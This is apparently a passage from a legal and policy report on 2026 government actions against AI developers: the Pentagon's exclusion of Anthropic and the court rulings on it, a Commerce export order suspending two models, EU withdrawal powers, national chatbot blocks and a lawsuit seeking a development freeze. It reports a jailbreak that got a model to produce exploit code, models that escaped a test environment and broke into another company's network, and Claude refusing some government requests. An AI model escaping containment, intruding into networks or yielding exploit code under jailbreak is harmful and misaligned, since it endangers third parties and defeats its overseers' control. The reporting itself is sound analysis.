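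Other large companies did lose their eligibility. In 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units after the company obtained thousands of pages of a rival's documents while competing for rocket launch contracts. The suspension lasted 20 months, although the Air Force granted waivers when it needed Boeing's rockets. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended IBM for about a week in 2008 over its conduct in a bid. In 2012 the agency suspended BP after the company agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Although BP was a major supplier of fuel to the military, it could not win new federal contracts or drilling leases for more than 15 months, until it signed a five-year administrative agreement.

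Large companies are therefore not immune from suspension, since Boeing, IBM and BP were all suspended. But their exclusions tend to be partial or short, with waivers for whatever the government cannot buy elsewhere, and they can usually negotiate an end to them.

### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

The Anthropic case began as a disagreement over contract terms. Much of the public evidence is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The company had a top-secret facility clearance and, from July 2025, a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always forbidden the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous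 warfare, in which the AI would select and attack targets without a human.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

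On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous to the military and the second that the military needs it.

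Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed two formal designations under two statutes.

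### What the two statutes allow

Both statutes require the head of the department to determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They differ in other ways that later mattered in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
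| What the exclusion covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | The agency's information technology more broadly, including subcontractors' work for it |
| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute | Before the decision, or as soon as practicable afterwards if the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
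| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry would let attackers into military systems. Two years later, Pentagon instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Other agencies can also use section 4713, which dates from 2018. The legal blog Notice & Comment says it is rarely used.

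Neither statute allows what Hegseth announced on 27 February. A contractor that uses Claude to write advertisements for its civilian products is not doing work for the Pentagon, and the government conceded in Lin's court that no statute supported a ban on that kind of business. The government had also not issued a government-wide exclusion order, which the 2018 law provides for, when the law firm Wiley published its analysis *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

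### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic went to court in San Francisco to challenge the section 3252 designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth. Judge Lin provisionally blocked all three on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids.

Much of Lin's evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. In the Pentagon's four-page risk memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained about the company's hostility in the press. No official had called the disputed limits a security risk in the two years they had been in force. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin could not reconcile this with a real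 fear of sabotage.

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, the government stopped relying on that risk and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

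She also found that the designation violated section 3252 itself, because openly refusing a contract term is not covert sabotage by an adversary. The Pentagon had not explained why milder measures would fail, and its own rules assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence chief, not to Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. The company should also have had notice and a chance to respond before losing its eligibility.

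Lin's suggestion that the ordinary debarment rules could have dealt with Anthropic as a subcontractor is less secure than the rest of her reasoning. The rule she quotes bars other contractors from giving a debarred company subcontracts above $45,000, but it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products. A contractor could therefore have kept using the standard commercial version of Claude in its defence work, which the Pentagon said it wanted to stop.

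### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend it while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI in wartime. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

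Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, focused on Claude's behavior. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. In his view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would fail it at a critical moment, even though Anthropic has no remote off-switch, because the model can refuse a task without any action by the company.

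The majority did not require bad intent. It read "manipulate" in the statute to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Based on their context and the law's history, she read the same words to mean deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She objected that under the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. At the hearing in May, she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

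The courts disagreed partly because the two statutes are worded differently. An American company fits more easily under "any person", the term Katsas applied, than under "an adversary", the term Lin applied. But their constitutional findings also conflict. Lin decided that the government had retaliated against speech, while the majority decided that it had reacted to the company's refusal of a contract term. Lin required notice before the exclusion, and the majority accepted prompt notice afterwards.

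They also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national-security work, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object. These details weaken the majority's examples but do not remove its underlying worry, because no test can cover every situation in a war. That worry applies to any developer's model, however, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier as a technology than comparable systems.

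On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive, which is a short record for such a forecast. In San Francisco, the government had appealed Lin's provisional order of March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios expected the government to appeal her final ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

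For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling lets contractors use Claude for everything else and lifts Trump's ban for the agencies it covers.

### What the exclusion cost

The largest figures for Anthropic's losses are its own forecasts. The company told Lin's court that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut the estimate, but Anthropic had a reason to make it high, and the estimate assumed the widest version of the ban.

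That version was in force for about four weeks before Lin blocked it in March. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. Trade associations told the court that contracts had ended and partnerships had frozen.

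Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported in September that, by Anthropic's own account, the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. That is a much stronger claim than the one Lin recorded a month earlier, which was a forecast that Anthropic would lose billions if her injunction ended.

Anthropic's revenue and valuation kept rising, and the government told Lin that this proved the company had suffered no stigma. She gave the argument little weight because her order had been preventing most of the damage. Her reasoning works for the wide ban but less well for the narrower exclusion under section 4713, which no court paused. Anthropic grew while that exclusion was in force, so the exclusion evidently did not cripple it. The company might have grown faster without it, but no published figure measures the difference.

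### A customer's choice or a penalty?

The government says it acted as a customer. An army cannot depend on a supplier that reserves the right to restrict how its product is used, particularly during a war, and other developers were willing to sell without such conditions. Even Lin agreed that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes. A customer may also reasonably ask its contractors not to supply it indirectly with a product it has rejected, which is roughly what the section 4713 exclusion does.

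But a dissatisfied customer normally just stops buying. Anthropic had offered to make the change easy, and the Pentagon could have let the contract end. Instead, the president cut Anthropic off from agencies that have no part in defence, Hegseth tried to cut it off from its private customers, and both denounced it publicly. Lin concluded that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The government's later conduct supports her conclusion. In April, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, while White House officials discussed further cooperation with the company.

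The exclusion still in force can be read as a harsh purchasing decision, although the officials who made it had just announced a punishment, but the wider ban cannot be read that way. In both cases, Anthropic lost business because it kept limits that it considered necessary for safety. The government could in principle use such a sanction to punish recklessness, but here it sanctioned a company for its caution, which gives other developers a reason to accept military terms without such limits.

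### How much leverage does exclusion give?

Government sales are a small part of most developers' income. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion annual revenue rate the company announced in February 2026. Losing such a contract alone would hardly change a company's plans.

The wider ban would have cost far more. If "multiple billions" is taken to mean $3 billion, for illustration, the loss would equal about 21 percent of revenue at the February rate, or 30 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. The share would be lower after a year of fast growth, but still large. Almost all of the additional loss would come from private companies that sell to the military and might drop Claude to protect their own contracts. The government can lawfully apply the ban only to the part of their business that involves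 work for the Pentagon.

The cost of the surviving exclusion must lie between those two figures, probably much nearer the lower one. It could exceed the value of the contract, because some contractors will find it simpler to drop Claude than to keep it away from their defence work. The label may also worry investors, and Anthropic complains that it harmed the company's reputation ahead of its planned stock market listing. Still, the company kept both limits, even after the government carried out its threat.

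Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so exclusion from public contracts would threaten little of their income. SpaceX has more to lose because it launches rockets for the government. But the government would also find it harder to do without those rockets, and would probably need waivers to keep using them, as the Air Force did with Boeing.

Exclusion is one of the fastest severe sanctions. The Pentagon went from ultimatum to formal designation in a week, and the D.C. Circuit left the exclusion in place throughout the lawsuit. But exclusion cannot stop a developer from training a dangerous model or selling it to other customers.

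## Can a government order a model withdrawn?

A government can order a model off the market, and the order can take effect within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The European Commission has had explicit power to order a withdrawal since August 2026. Several countries have also blocked particular AI services, usually for a few weeks.

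### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which was released to the general public, refuses many cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

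Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the models to a "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and did not mention the jailbreak.

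The administration and Anthropic disagree about what came before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, Anthropic says it received an ultimatum without technical details and no genuine request to cooperate. The public evidence does not settle which account is right.

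They also disagree about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

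Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the department, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic says that researchers from the centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why one flaw in the safeguards, even a serious one, justified a worldwide shutdown on ninety minutes' notice.

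### What changed before access returned

The department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, eighteen days after imposing it, and the public could use Fable again the next day.

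By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, which Anthropic acknowledges as a drawback.

The company also made wider promises. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also listed early government access to its most capable models, and staff and computing power for joint research. It was already doing some of this work. Still, a dispute over one jailbreak ended with commitments about models that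 did not yet exist, and the two sides negotiated them in private.

### Export law and the is-informed letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system through regulations. These regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

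Most licence requirements come from published rules that apply to every exporter, but an is-informed letter applies to one company, takes effect when it arrives and is usually secret. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. Those letters typically concerned particular customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

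An is-informed letter also needs approval from fewer departments. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that they did not have to approve the letter to Anthropic.

The licence requirement was close to a ban. Anthropic could in theory have applied for a licence and carried on, but the letter relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Officials review applications under that regulation with a presumption of denial, according to the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

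Bloomberg reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. Under the 2018 act, a person who wilfully violates the controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The department can also impose civil penalties without a criminal trial and revoke a company's right to export anything. A $1 million fine would matter little to Anthropic, whose annual revenue rate had passed $47 billion in May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), but prison for its managers or the loss of its foreign customers would be much more serious.

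Courts offer companies less protection against export-control orders than against most agency actions. Normally, a company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and argue that an agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the required procedure. Judge Lin relied partly on that act when she struck down one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. But Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the act's rules on procedure and judicial review. A company can still argue that the order violates the Constitution or that the department lacked the power to issue it, but judges rarely accept the second argument unless the agency has plainly gone beyond its statute.

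Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did on 23 June. Legion, an American company with developers in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

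### Did the order exceed the statute?

The main argument against the order is that using a model over the internet does not export it. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights and code stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau had long taken this view of cloud software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests the department did not already have that power, but legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

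The department has three possible replies. The first is that access to a model resembles handing over the technology if enough access lets a rival copy much of what the model can do. A rival can try this through distillation, in which it asks another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

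A second reply is that the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, and a model that gives them to a foreign user has certainly released them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this argument plausible, but it justifies a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters cannot be trusted to stop such answers. The argument also does not match the letter, which required a licence for the models themselves and identified no dangerous category of answers.

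The third reply, that the weights are technology, is the strongest but covers the fewest people. It would justify keeping the weights from Anthropic's foreign engineers, but not cutting off a customer in Toronto who never receives them.

Even if access counts as an export, the department still needed a legal ground for controlling it. It named two, and both have gaps. One, the military-intelligence regulation, explicitly allows letters to individual companies, but it covers only a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order applied to citizens of every country. It also defines military-intelligence use narrowly, as developing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of an intelligence service. The department could reply that an online service cannot reliably keep out Chinese or Russian spies without checking everyone. Mayer Brown accepts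 that Fable's reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that applied to every foreign person.

The other ground is a section of the 2018 act on emerging technologies. The text on FindLaw allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export", but it applies to technology that the government has already identified through a process that includes public notice and comment. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process. The letter came only ten days after the president's June order on AI and three days after the release, so it is hard to see when a public comment period could have taken place.

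The department seems to have acted as quickly as the first ground allows and as broadly as the second allows. A court might well have upheld a narrower order that covered only the weights, or only access from the listed countries. The worldwide ban on access looks much harder to defend, although judges tend to trust the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

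Critics also suspected that the order was retaliation, and they had some reason to. Secretary Hegseth, who had excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work in March, celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Anthropic was not the only company to face pressure. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request.

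### A threat to other developers

OpenAI's limited release suggests that the department may not need to send many more letters. The president's order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their models before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". OpenAI said its limits were temporary while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. It did not cite fear of a letter as a reason, but it had just seen a competitor lose its main product overnight.

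Such a letter is in one respect a more believable threat than dissolution, because the government can withdraw it as easily as it sent it. However, it does more harm the longer it stays in force. Customers can go without a model for two weeks, but if they expect more shutdowns they will build on something else. Five senators warned in a 3 August letter on access to AI models (U.S. Senate, 2026) that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and reported that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the shutdown. The share price may have risen for other reasons, but the senators' broader concern is reasonable. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because of the same concern.

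Several critics do not object to the power itself. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The senators want published standards and a way to appeal. The Atlantic Council proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. The June order would have ended before that deadline, so the written finding would have affected it more than the time limit.

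### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the kind of explicit power that the American order lacked. This power applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Developers have the strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

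Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of scientific advisers. The Commission can require the developer to provide access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

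Article 93 contains the severe sanction. The Commission can, where "necessary and appropriate", require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Restriction limits how the developer offers the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall is also meant to disable copies customers already have. Although Article 93 uses the word "request" for these measures, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one.

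The office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Anthropic's settlement with Lutnick followed a similar pattern, but a European developer would know the regulator's powers in advance and could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The order would normally stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it.

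The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay the act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The proposal would not change the start date of the Commission's enforcement powers, but it would let the AI Office supervise products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

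No order to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model seems to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission had then held the power for only four months, and the procedure may involve questions, an evaluation and a dialogue, so the lack of a public order is weak evidence of whether it is willing to use the power. It may also have sent requests for information without announcing them.

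### National blocks

National regulators have acted sooner, using older laws. Italy's data protection authority used European privacy law against two chatbots, and Indonesia and Malaysia used their powers over online content against Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company.

| Country and service | Began | Lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | 31 March 2023 | Four weeks | OpenAI added privacy notices, a way to object to training on personal data, and age checks |
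| Italy, DeepSeek | 30 January 2025 | No public sign that it has ended | – |
| Indonesia, Grok | 10 January 2026 | About three weeks | The company promised safeguards, and Indonesia restored access under supervision |
| Malaysia, Grok | 11 January 2026 | 12 days | The company added safeguards that satisfied the regulator |

The Italian authority forbade OpenAI to process Italians' personal data but did not order ChatGPT offline. OpenAI closed the service in Italy because it could not run it without processing that data. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its refusal to cooperate may explain why its dispute lasted so much longer than OpenAI's. The Grok blocks followed an outcry over sexual images that the chatbot had made of real people, including children.

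These blocks worked best on companies that wanted to return to the market, and they led to modest changes. Users could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which disguises where a connection comes from. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, so people in Italy could run them on their own computers or use them through another company.

### Development inside the company

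Almost all these orders restrict who may use a model or whether a company may offer it. A developer could obey every one of them and keep training its next model. After 12 June, Anthropic's American employees could still work with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the letter restricted access by nationality, not type of work. Its foreign researchers were barred from both models until the second letter exempted them from the Mythos restriction two weeks later. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could shut out some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. An export order can therefore slow a laboratory that depends on foreign staff, but one with enough American engineers could carry on.

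The AI Act has a similar boundary, generally exempting research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to its preamble, a model also counts as on the market if the developer uses it internally in a way that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights. Other purely internal use does not count. Once a model is on sale, the Commission can examine how the company assessed its risks, but it has no clear power to stop the training of an unreleased model.

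This gap matters because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. According to the senators' letter, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. An order against selling those models would not have prevented the break-in. A developer can also use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor, and withdrawing older products might free computing power for that work.

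A withdrawal order still puts indirect pressure on development, because sales pay for training. A short ban costs a developer some revenue and embarrasses it, while a long one could make investors doubt that they will get their money back. But a developer with large reserves, or with a parent company that has other profitable businesses, could keep developing models for years. Like dissolution, a withdrawal order cannot remove copies of weights that are already public.

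## Can a court halt AI development?

A court can issue an injunction forbidding a company to train a new model, which a withdrawal order generally cannot do. Managers who defy an injunction can go to jail. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California judge to freeze development at five AI companies. No court is known to have issued such an order against a frontier developer, and the nonprofits would have to win several difficult arguments to get one.

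### How a plaintiff wins an injunction

A preliminary injunction lasts until the trial is over, and a permanent one follows a victory at trial. The US Supreme Court set out the federal test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the effect of naval sonar on whales. Plaintiffs must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money cannot make up for it. The Court held that a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough, and that the Navy's need to train its sailors outweighed the danger to the whales in any case. The federal test for a permanent injunction is similar, except that the plaintiff must already have won.

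When deciding whether to grant an injunction before trial, California courts consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. A strong case on one can make up for a weaker case on the other, but a plaintiff with no chance of winning cannot get an injunction.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, put this trade-off into a formula in 1986. A judge should grant the order if

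P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, H₁ is the harm to the plaintiff without the order, and H₂ is the harm to the defendant with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a freeze until trial would cost the developers $20 billion and that the plaintiffs have a 10 percent chance of winning. The right-hand side is then $18 billion, so the judge should grant the freeze if H₁ is above $180 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a 1 percent chance of one before the trial ends makes H₁ $100 billion, and the developers win. A 2 percent chance makes it $200 billion, and the plaintiffs win.

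The result depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Judges have good reason to want evidence that harm is likely before they weigh its size, because otherwise a large enough imagined disaster would justify stopping almost anything.

A private plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction in California must normally post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order proves wrong. In the example, a full bond would be $20 billion. The judge sets the amount and can excuse plaintiffs who cannot afford it, but might hesitate to let a charity impose such a loss without risking its own money. Public officials do not have to post a bond, and permanent injunctions do not require one.

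Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court. Federal judges can impose fines that grow daily until a company obeys. California's penalties are smaller, up to $1,000 and five days in jail for each act of contempt. Under the state's unfair-competition law, public officials can also collect up to $6,000 for each day of a continuing violation, or about $2.2 million a year. A frontier developer could easily pay that, so the threat of jail would be a stronger deterrent.

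Courts sometimes order people out of an industry. In 2022 a federal judge banned Martin Shkreli, a drug company executive, from the pharmaceutical business for life. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Moves to Hold Martin Shkreli, Infamous Pharma Bro* (2026) announced that the state had joined the Federal Trade Commission and other states in asking a court to hold him in contempt for breaking the ban. Someone therefore has to watch for breaches years after a judge signs an injunction.

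### What the nonprofits want

The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's former attorney general. The plaintiffs want the judge to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of the complaint, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They separately ask the judge to stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

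The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks
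- putting advanced systems into use despite a risk of catastrophe
- putting systems into use that break into other people's computers
- putting systems into use that their developers could lose control of

As of 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the companies' first filings were not due before mid-December.

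### Can these groups sue?

Plaintiffs need standing, a stake of their own in the dispute. Since California voters tightened the rule for unfair-competition suits in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from the companies' models.

That argument has a good chance in a California court. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time countering one of Aetna's policies. The companies can reply that campaigning about AI is no loss to a group founded to do it. This objection is weaker against Irreplaceable Education Fund, which says it shifted resources from other work, and the case can continue if even one plaintiff has standing.

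Federal courts are stricter about standing. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something. The companies might want to move the case to federal court for this reason. But if a federal judge found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the judge would have to send the case back to the California state court instead of dismissing it.

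The companies would also need a legal ground for moving the case to federal court. Defendants can often do this when the two sides are from different states, but not normally when a defendant is based in the state where the plaintiff sued, and most of these developers are based in California. The companies could argue that the suit depends on federal law, or that they build models under the direction of federal agencies. Oil companies tried both arguments when cities and states sued them over climate change, and federal appeals courts mostly sent those cases back to state court. The plaintiffs can weaken the first argument by basing their hacking claims on California's computer-crime statute instead of the federal one.

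### Are the companies breaking any law?

No statute in force forbids a company from building a more capable AI model. A bill that Sanders and Casar proposed in Congress would forbid this, and the companies can cite the bill as evidence that current law does not.

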